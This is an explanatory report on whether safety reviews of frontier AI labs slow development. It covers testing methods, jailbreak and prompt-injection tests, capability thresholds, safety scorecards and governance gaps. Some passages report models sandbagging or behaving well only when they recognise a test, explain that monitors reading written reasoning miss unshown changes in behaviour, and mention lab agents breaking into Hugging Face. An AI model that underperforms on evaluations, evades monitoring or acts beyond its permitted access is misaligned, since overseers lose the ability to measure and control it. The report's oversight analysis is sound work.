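# Whether safety reviews of frontier AI labs constrain how fast they develop more capable systems

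## What is a safety review of an AI lab, and what would it mean for one to slow development?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Because their models could help cause disasters, a growing number of people check their work: the labs' own staff, invited specialists, government institutes and outside critics. A safety review is any structured assessment of a lab's models or safety practices that ends in a finding. The finding may concern a model, a safeguard (a measure that lowers risk, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests), or the lab's reasoning for judging a risk acceptable.

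Backers of safety reviews differ on whether reviews should slow development. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, access to its internal systems. According to the Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, AI companies were pitching such evaluators as a guardrail that would not slow development. But in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish counted evaluators inside the company as part of its commitment to "pacing the frontier", chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase for slowing the industry until safety measures catch up. The two descriptions are compatible if evaluators only check that a lab has slowed down after someone else decided it should, in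 which case the reviews themselves would not slow development.

### How a model comes into being, and when a review can happen

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, divides the making of an AI system into six stages, from collecting data to updating a finished product. Four moments in this process matter most for safety reviews.

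Pretraining comes early and costs the most. The model learns from a vast body of text and other data over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for succeeding at tasks, such as writing code that runs, and penalising it for failing. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. The lab's own staff and systems then start to use the model, which is called internal deployment, and the lab may later release it to customers or the public. These stages overlap, so a lab can be selling one model while using a better one in-house and pretraining a third.

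The natural time for a safety review is when a model is finished and someone has to decide whether to release it. For example, METR (2025) evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that November. By that stage a lab has already paid for training, and a bad result can hold back the product but can't remove the capability the lab has gained. A review could also happen before staff start using a model or before a new training run. A review before training would have to rely on evidence from the previous model and the state of the lab's safeguards.

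Some reviews arrive after the models they cover have been trained. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November and covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. A risk report is a periodic document in which a lab sets out the overall catastrophic risk from its models and why it accepts that risk. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Between the two dates, Anthropic finished training at least two more models, according to the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic may well have heard METR's view before the public did, but a verdict on July's models came too late to affect how the company trained them.

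Outsiders know least about how AI labs use their models internally, which Bengio and colleagues identify as a gap in public knowledge. The gap matters because a model that is never sold can still be dangerous. Thieves can steal it, it can misbehave inside the company's systems, and it can help build its successor.

### Who does the reviewing, and what they look for

The oldest kind of review is the lab's own sign-off, in which staff test the model, managers decide, and the lab publishes a system card reporting the tests and conclusions. Labs also invite commissioned outside evaluators, such as METR or the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, to test models or criticise risk reports. Embedded evaluators are outside evaluators who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, as six METR staff now do at Anthropic. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the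 US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. Other outside groups publish scorecards that grade several labs, working mainly from documents and company surveys. Labs cannot opt out of audits required by law, but such audits are rare. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn any risk-management practices into legal requirements.

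People use "audit" loosely for all of these, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it more strictly. In the paper, verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a lab's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. A frontier AI audit does both against a stated standard, with deep access to information the lab does not publish. Most outside assessments fall well short of that because they rely on public documents and products.

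Most of the effort in safety reviews goes to four catastrophic risks. One is biological and chemical weapons, because a model might give a novice help that previously only an expert could give. Another is cyberattacks, which AI agents have already carried out, including several widely reported hacking incidents in 2026.

Another risk is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. By September, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, had reported that a number of researchers and industry leaders thought the danger was urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra also warned that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful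 system might try to undermine human control. A lab can therefore reasonably dispute a review's judgement of this risk, which makes the review a weak way to force the lab to do something expensive.

The last risk is AI that speeds up its own development. Unlike the other risks, the harm here is the faster pace itself. If models do more and more of the research that produces better models, capability could rise faster than safeguards or reviewers can keep up.

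### Three meanings of "pace"

Saying that a review slowed a lab down could mean that it delayed a release, delayed training, or lowered the rate at which capability rises. One of these can easily happen without the others, as a hypothetical example shows.

A hypothetical lab, Tarn, finishes training a new model every six months and releases it two months later. Each model scores eight points higher than the last on an index of capability. Tarn 1 finished training on 1 October 2025 with a score of 142 and was released on 1 December. Tarn 2 finished on 1 April 2026 with 150 and is due for release on 1 June. Tarn 3 should finish on 1 October 2026 with 158.

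In May 2026 outside testers find that slightly reworded requests about biological weapons get past Tarn 2's filter. The lab holds the release for three months, rebuilds the filter and puts the model on sale on 1 September. Meanwhile its engineers have been using Tarn 2 since April, and Tarn 3 finishes on time and goes on sale on 1 December. Someone who watched only the releases would think progress had slowed to about 11 points a year (eight points in nine months) and then jumped to 32 (eight points in three months), but inside the company it stayed at 16 points a year throughout.

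Tarn could have responded in other ways, with other results.

| Tarn's response to the finding | Tarn 2 released | Tarn 3 finishes training | Tarn 3's score | Gain per year between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 June | 1 October | 158 | 16 |
| Holds the release for three months | 1 September | 1 October | 158 | 16 |
| Pauses reinforcement learning for six weeks | 1 June | 12 November | 158 | 13 |
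| Moves researchers and chips to safety work | 1 June | 1 October | 155 | 10 |

The pause in training may or may not slow development. If Tarn uses the idle weeks to prepare the following model, and Tarn 4 arrives on 1 April 2027 with 166 points as planned, then the gain over the whole year is 16 points and the pause has not changed the rate. The response in the last row lowers the rate most, even though Tarn misses no date and no journalist would write about a delay.

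Holding back a release might speed a lab up a little if the chips that would have served customers go to research instead. It could also slow the lab down by reducing its revenue. The effect depends on how short of chips and money the lab is.

Anthropic's record this year shows a gap between the models it releases and the capability it has reached internally. The Indian Express reported METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Unreleased models drove the speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that there was a single jump with the model called Mythos and no other change in the rate.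 That argument fails once the internal models are included.

### How a finding could change what a lab does

A safety review can affect development only if something connects it to a decision, and there are four plausible connections.

A review may slow development if the lab has committed to act on certain findings. Many labs publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with one and listed possible responses ranging from restricting access to pausing deployment or development. In principle, these commitments can slow all three kinds of pace. But the lab writes the rule, usually decides whether a model has triggered it, and can in most cases rewrite it. Such rules also cover only some findings. METR (2026) concluded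 in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. A commitment to act when a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability does not require a lab to act when a review finds its argument weak.

The law may instead make a review's findings grounds for a fine, an order or a ban. This is the only way a review can constrain a lab without the lab's cooperation, and so far it is the least developed.

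Customers, staff and investors can also press a lab. Brundage and colleagues describe how government agencies and large firms could insist on a credible audit before they buy, and how insurers, some of whom now exclude harms from AI altogether, could insure labs that pass. Such pressure mainly affects what a lab sells. It would probably have little effect on a model that stays inside the company, unless staff objected.

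A finding may also reveal a problem that the lab did not know about and wants to fix. Brundage and colleagues point to testing by the British and American government institutes, which identified safety problems that developers then voluntarily addressed before release. A quick fix need not delay anything, so the route that works most smoothly may have the least effect on the pace of development. Similarly, after their own tests in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that new models would help someone make biological weapons, so they strengthened the safeguards on those models. This may have improved safety, but it does not show that development slowed.

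### What would the lab have done otherwise?

A delay that follows a finding is poor evidence that the finding caused it. To show that it did, a study has to establish what the lab would have done without the finding, and explain how an outsider could know that.

In the earlier example, Tarn held its model from 1 June to 1 September. If the data centre that was to serve the model's customers did not open until 20 August, Tarn could not have released the model before then whatever the testers found, and the review accounts for at most 12 days of the three-month delay. Tarn might still announce that it had waited three months for safety. Companies have good reasons to prefer that explanation, and few outsiders would know about the data centre.

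Incidents, rivals and governments also make it hard to tell how much a review slowed development. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety in 2026, a change to their training schedules, but they did so after a wave of incidents in which their models had misbehaved. When a review follows an incident, its effect is only what it adds, such as a longer pause than the lab would have chosen without it.

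Outsiders can better judge whether a safety finding delayed a release if the lab had already announced a release date, which shows the original plan. It also helps if the lab changed what the reviewers criticised, or if a similar model without such a finding came out on time. The best evidence would be testimony from someone who saw the internal schedule but does not work for the lab. Embedded evaluators are interesting partly because they may be able to provide it.

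Observers can also underestimate a review's effect. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lab which expects an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. If so, the review has changed the lab's behavior before producing any findings, and the only visible results are a clean report and an on-time release. A lack of visible delays is therefore weaker evidence that reviews have little effect than it seems, though not every precaution a lab takes is due to reviews.

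Of the three kinds of pace, release dates are the easiest to check. Training schedules usually become known only if the lab discloses them, and the rate of capability gain is the hardest to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Even public models are becoming harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. When a test runs out of hard questions, scores flatten, which can make it look as if the lab has slowed down.

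## What do the reviews examine, and how do they reach a verdict?

The most detailed review of a new model is usually its maker's own. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its review of the model is a good example because both the rules and the results are public. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes the company's safety rules, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results.

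### A lab's own review, step by step

The lab starts by deciding which dangers to test for. OpenAI tracks an ability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instant or impossible to undo. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI studies several other abilities without setting thresholds for them, including a model's ability to copy itself and spread, and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Progress in those areas does not by itself oblige the company to act.

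Testers then give the model tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. They can't ask a model to help build a real pathogen, so biological tests rely on exam questions, planning exercises and sometimes human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a related task with and without the model. Tests of self-improvement can be closer to the real activity. Mowshowitz lists the five tests OpenAI used on GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor it released in November. One gives the model the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and asks what went wrong. Another asks it to write a small program that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip. The others measure how much it can cut the time needed to train a small language model, how much it can improve a trained model on a fixed budget, and how well it does in machine-learning competitions. These tasks cover parts of a researcher's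 job, and Mowshowitz thinks they are good enough only in combination with the staff's own experience of using the model, which outsiders don't have.

A test result shows the minimum a model can do, so testers try to draw out its full ability, a process they call elicitation. They give the model suitable tools and plenty of time, improve its instructions, use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and let it try repeatedly. The number of attempts alone can change the finding. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a test network on each try, a tester who runs one attempt will probably record a failure, but a tester who runs 12 has a 72% chance of seeing at least one success. The second result is more useful because a real attacker can also try 12 times. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and readers can't easily detect it from the published score.

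The reviews also test a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI tried a fixed set of jailbreaks on Astra. Half came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist one attacker. OpenAI also used attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and counted Astra as successful only if it gave no harmful help in any of a given number of attempts. This standard is demanding, because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. Both tests targeted the model without the filters that surround it in the finished product, so they don't show how well the other protections work.

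OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect the model. Resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so roughly one attack in 480 succeeded, down from one in 27. Other tests look for misaligned behaviour, meaning harmful or unauthorised actions that no user asked for. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

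The lab then compares its results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's two thresholds, a model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. It judged Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level, because Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That description includes no numbers, and "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgement, so two careful people could disagree about the same scores.

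The framework also moved part of Astra's review earlier. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment test before staff can use it, then restricts its use for a while before making it more widely available inside the company. OpenAI also encrypts saved copies of the model and monitors the model's work, alerting people who can stop it. These controls were only partly a response to the threshold, as OpenAI had already tightened its rules for training and testing after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

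Test results alone do not determine the verdict. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own safety leaders, considers the evidence and recommends what to do. Senior executives, who are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with rivals, make the decision and can overrule the group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine companies, urged OpenAI to remove this power.

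The company publishes the system card with the model, so outsiders see the evidence only after the decision has been made. They may also have to search for the threshold assessment, the part that matters most. OpenAI placed it tenth in the Astra card, after sections on health advice and hallucinations, but in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) it comes straight after the account of internal use. The card can also change after release. Within three weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI had corrected the results of a health test that it had set up wrongly and expanded the alignment section to stress that a lack of observed failures does not make a model reliable in every setting.

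### What government testers and METR add

Outside testers bring their own tests, which matters because a lab's model may have trained on material that resembles the lab's tests, and because the same outside test can compare models from different labs. The UK AI Security Institute examined Astra's alignment and how well monitors could follow its reasoning. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI systems, ran further alignment tests on Astra. OpenAI brought in Sequitur Research and SecureBio to test GPT-6.2 on biology, and the UK institute and the security company Irregular to test it on hacking.

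The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models at the same stage as the UK institute, after most training is finished and before launch. A lab can lengthen this period by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a preview, and kept testing and coordinating with partners while it worked towards a broader release.

The UK institute's hardest hacking test illustrates the method and how it can go wrong. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In earlier tests, the designers had planted a route for an attacker to find, but here a model had to find its own. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median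 run taking about 15 hours and costing $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

However, Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though no login details. The test therefore showed what they could do once inside a network, but not whether they could have broken in from outside. The institute still regards the results as a minimum, because it saw the models behave in ways that suggested they could do more. The comparison between models is probably the most reliable part of the finding, because GPT-5.6 Sol seems likely to have had the same head start and still failed every time.

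The institute tested model versions that lacked the public guardrails against cyberattacks. This is the right way to learn what a model can do and what a thief could do with it, but a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with the product. The institute reports what the model did, and the lab decides whether to release it.

METR's reviews of risk reports assess a lab's argument. A lab that claims its overall risk is low has to support that claim with evidence about what its models can do, how they tend to behave and whether its monitoring would catch them misbehaving. METR checks whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the conclusion follows, using whatever unpublished material the lab agrees to share. It can accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it, which it could not do from a test score alone. In May, for instance, METR faulted Anthropic's argument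 on automated research without showing that the risk was high.

These reviews look at models already in use, so they are less suited to stopping a particular launch than to catching a lab that has gradually persuaded itself to accept more risk. Any changes they lead to are likely to be in the next risk report or the safeguards on a later model.

### Grading companies from documents

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grouped the 37 indicators in its Summer 2026 index into six domains. Ten concern information sharing, nine current harms and six risk assessment, with four each for safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability. Some indicators are scores on public safety benchmarks. Others concern what a company has done or promised, such as whether it lets outsiders test a model before release or has a whistleblowing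 policy. One is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which is closer to a policy position than a safety practice. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey.

The institute emailed that 35-question survey on 20 April, and five of the nine companies replied. Its staff combined the answers with public evidence up to 3 June and sent the files to seven reviewers, most of them academics in machine learning or AI governance. Each reviewer graded only the domains in their areas of expertise, from A to F, against a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies against one another. The institute did not weight the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base the governance grade mainly on whistleblowing, which accounts for three of the four governance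 indicators, while another could look mainly at who controls the company.

The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains, with each counting equally. An indicator therefore tends to count for more if its domain has fewer indicators. If a reviewer weighted every indicator within a domain equally, a company's strategy for preventing existential catastrophe would make up one twenty-fourth of its overall grade, and the publication of its system prompts (the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers) one sixtieth. This difference comes from the number of indicators in each domain, so it could arise without anyone deciding how much more the strategy should count.

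Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used a narrower and more mechanical method. They work for or with SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They assessed only the safety frameworks of 12 companies, not system cards or research papers, against 65 criteria they drew from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept for each kind of danger.

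The researchers scored each company on every criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, giving lower marks when a company said it "may consider" something than when it promised to do it. They weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be and gave equal weight to four broad dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, a second scored governance, and two more checked the results. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with one can find the exact passage in dispute. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four dimensions, in that order. These average 34.25%, and its published total is 34%.

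The precision applies only to what companies have written down. A company could earn a good mark for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold were so high that no model ever reached it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results its framework had promised. They also disclose that SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. The study is out of date on Anthropic because it covers version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025, which version 3 replaced in February 2026.

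### Working one grade through

The index's grades are harder to recalculate because the institute keeps the reviewers' individual marks confidential. It gave Anthropic 2.66 points overall, a C+. On its scale, a B is worth 3.0 and a C+ 2.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. Anthropic's published grades convert to points as follows.

| Domain | Grade | Points for that grade | Points for the next grade up |
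|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Average | | 2.55 | 2.90 |

The six grades average 2.55, which is 0.11 below the published score. The stated method can explain the gap if the institute calculates the overall score from the reviewers' unrounded domain averages, which it has to round to print as letter grades.

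The institute also appears to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ although it is much nearer to a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 became a C although a C+ starts at 2.3. If the institute also rounded down the domain grades, Anthropic's average before rounding could be anything from 2.55 to just under 2.90, a range that includes 2.66. The other eight companies' scores are also consistent with rounding down. Each is above the average of the company's letter grades, whereas rounding to the nearest grade would probably have left some below it.

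The exercise also shows that one reviewer can change a company's overall grade. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them had raised Anthropic by a full letter, the domain average would have risen by 0.33 and the overall score by about 0.06, enough to turn the C+ into a B-. OpenAI's drop from a C+ in the previous edition to a C is just as fragile, because OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 in an edition with a new panel member and two new indicators. A drop that small could easily reflect changes in the panel rather than in the company.

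### How the grades and tests can mislead

The Future of Life Institute cannot verify most of what companies tell it, and it says that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. For instance, it did not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. A careful but secretive lab will therefore score lower than it deserves, a lab that neglects its good written policies will score higher, and neither scorecard can be used to identify these labs.

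The index and SaferAI's scorecard both cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The index ranks them in that order, and SaferAI's ranking differs only in putting Meta (21%) a point ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). Stelling and colleagues attribute this difference to Meta's more explicit commitments on paper, and point out that AI Lab Watch, a third scorecard with a broader remit, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The scorecards agree on who leads, but they are not independent. The index used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for its safety-frameworks domain, and all three projects rely heavily on documents from the same companies. They also disagree on how good the leaders are. Anthropic's C+ in the index suggests a modest pass, while its 34% from SaferAI suggests a failure, although the researchers describe SaferAI's standard as aspirational.

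Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems, but the strongest models are becoming too capable for them to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026, METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. OpenAI has retired some of its prompt-injection tests because recent models resist nearly every attack in them. The UK institute expected the Zero Energy test to last through the year, but models have already completed it.

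This weakens the simplest argument a lab can make for releasing a model. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. If the model fails a hard test, that is good evidence that it lacks the ability. Once it passes, the lab must rely more on its safeguards and on the model's good behaviour, which are harder to establish.

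Models that recognise tests make the results less reliable. A model that holds back on a weapons test will look less capable than it is, and one that behaves well only because it recognises a test will look better aligned than it is. Either error makes a threshold less likely to trigger restrictions, so a review can fail to slow a lab down even when staff are willing to act on its findings. OpenAI acknowledges that test awareness limits what its alignment tests show, and reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

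GPT-6.2 Astra may have underperformed on its biology tests. OpenAI found little change since GPT-6 Astra in its own tests, but Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model sensed it was being tested and did not try its hardest, whether deliberately or not. The results could also differ because the groups used different tests, and a new model can get better at some tasks while getting worse at others. Still, his explanation is difficult to rule out, because GPT-6 Astra could underperform without OpenAI's monitors noticing when the company instructed it to. That is weaker evidence than catching the model underperforming unprompted.

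OpenAI looks for the problem by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers and counting the cases in which the model considers how testers will grade or monitor it. In September the company revised the Astra card to emphasise that this count covers only what the model writes. It misses any case in which the model's behaviour changes but its written reasoning doesn't show why.

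## Which safeguards against catastrophic risk do the reviews find lacking?

Reviewers who work from documents mostly criticise the labs' rules, especially those on who decides that a model is safe and who checks that decision. Testers of the models find that some safeguards have improved but all still fail sometimes.

### Two scorecards with low marks

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no company higher than a C+ in the Summer 2026 index and failed three of the nine: xAI, DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France).

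| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
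| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Four of the eight companies in both editions got a lower grade in the later one, and only Meta got a higher grade. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, but it stopped answering the institute's survey, so missing information may explain part of its fall.

The weakest domain was existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. According to the report's text, no company exceeds a C- in this domain, but the highest grade in its table is a D+. Both are true, but anyone who read only the text would think the leaders did slightly better than they did.

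Stelling and colleagues gave the written safety frameworks of 12 companies low marks too.

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
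| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best provisions combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row is the score a company would get if it copied the strongest provision any of the 12 companies wrote for each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, so an unrealistic standard can't explain all of the low marks. The gap between this score and the median is widest in governance. These omissions are the hardest to excuse, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough. In risk analysis, even the best provisions reach only 39%, perhaps because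 nobody yet knows how to quantify these risks.

Some companies earned high marks for describing how they test. Anthropic got 100% for how often it evaluates its models, because it was the only company to set a schedule based on both elapsed time and growth in computing power. OpenAI got 90% for explaining how it draws out a model's full ability. Meta and xAI scored highest for describing how a disaster might unfold, but they got only 41% and 31%. No company got more than 10% for searching for dangers that nobody has listed yet.

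### Thresholds that outsiders can check

A capability threshold constrains a lab only if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds. Some defined them as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help counts as meaningful. A human uplift trial would be the natural way to measure this, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that no company had run one on the flagship models in the index.

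OpenAI comes closer with one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement, which an outsider with access to the company's records could check. A model crosses it if it enables a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and if that speed lasts for several months.

A precise threshold can also embarrass a company whose model exceeds it. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on hacking tests. The final framework, published that August, left them out. xAI may have had a good reason for dropping them, but critics can no longer say that Grok 4 exceeds a limit in the company's policy.

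The frameworks are just as vague about safeguards. No company scored above 10% for stating how well its protections against misuse must work, for instance that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks may succeed. No company states both the severity and the probability of harm it would accept. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say whether it would accept a 1% chance of that or one in a million. Stelling and colleagues accept that some of this vagueness may be practical while the science is unsettled. But unless a lab sets a limit, a review can't show that the lab has exceeded it.

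### Who can stop a launch

OpenAI's executives can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the index's reviewers found similar weaknesses at other labs. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions, and xAI's doesn't name anyone with the authority to make them.

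Stelling and colleagues found that the median company scored 0% for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75%, and the index's reviewers also credited it for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety framework. Having such an officer is better than having none, but one who works for the chief executive may still find it hard to refuse a launch. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defends its change by arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

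### Independent checks, and checks before internal use

Almost no company in the index gets genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong internal tests for deception and automated research, but reviewers noted that it had no independent audit. They found no formal audit at Google DeepMind either. Outside testers examine some models, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay them. Payment alone doesn't discredit a review, since companies also pay their financial auditors, but financial auditors work to standards that their clients don't write.

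Few of the frameworks would fix this. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, and all 12 scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check on whether their protections against misuse are good enough, and both made it optional. The index's evidence stops in June 2026, so it doesn't reflect the access that Anthropic gave METR in October.

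Reviews also tend to come too late to cover a model's use inside the company. OpenAI, the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, reported that testers finished only after staff had been using the model broadly for a period. Testing that ends this late can still protect customers, but it can't prevent any harm the model has already done to the company's code or research.

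OpenAI has since narrowed this gap by requiring models to pass an alignment test before staff can use them. The index had recommended in July that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use, but the Hugging Face break-in that month probably gave the company a stronger reason to act. OpenAI runs the test itself, so outsiders still have no say in whether a model passes.

### Stolen models and misused ones

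A lab that keeps its model private has to guard the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its filters. The index doesn't grade this protection, so the best available comparison is SaferAI's assessment of the frameworks. Amazon scored highest, at 74%, with nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10%, and xAI and the South Korean company Naver 0%. Amazon sells cloud computing and has long had to explain its security to customers, so its lead may reflect better documentation rather than better protection against theft.

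The companies' scores change on the question of how much security would be enough. OpenAI got 10% because it declined to set a level. Google DeepMind got 75% because it ties its capability thresholds to security levels from RAND, an American research organisation, and explains why each level is necessary.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared closed models with open ones, whose weights anyone can download, which gives an idea of the harm that could follow if a closed model's weights were stolen. AISI says that once weights are public, people can permanently remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody can monitor. In July 2026 it found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use this lag to prepare, but they would lose it if a thief released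 a closed lab's newest model.

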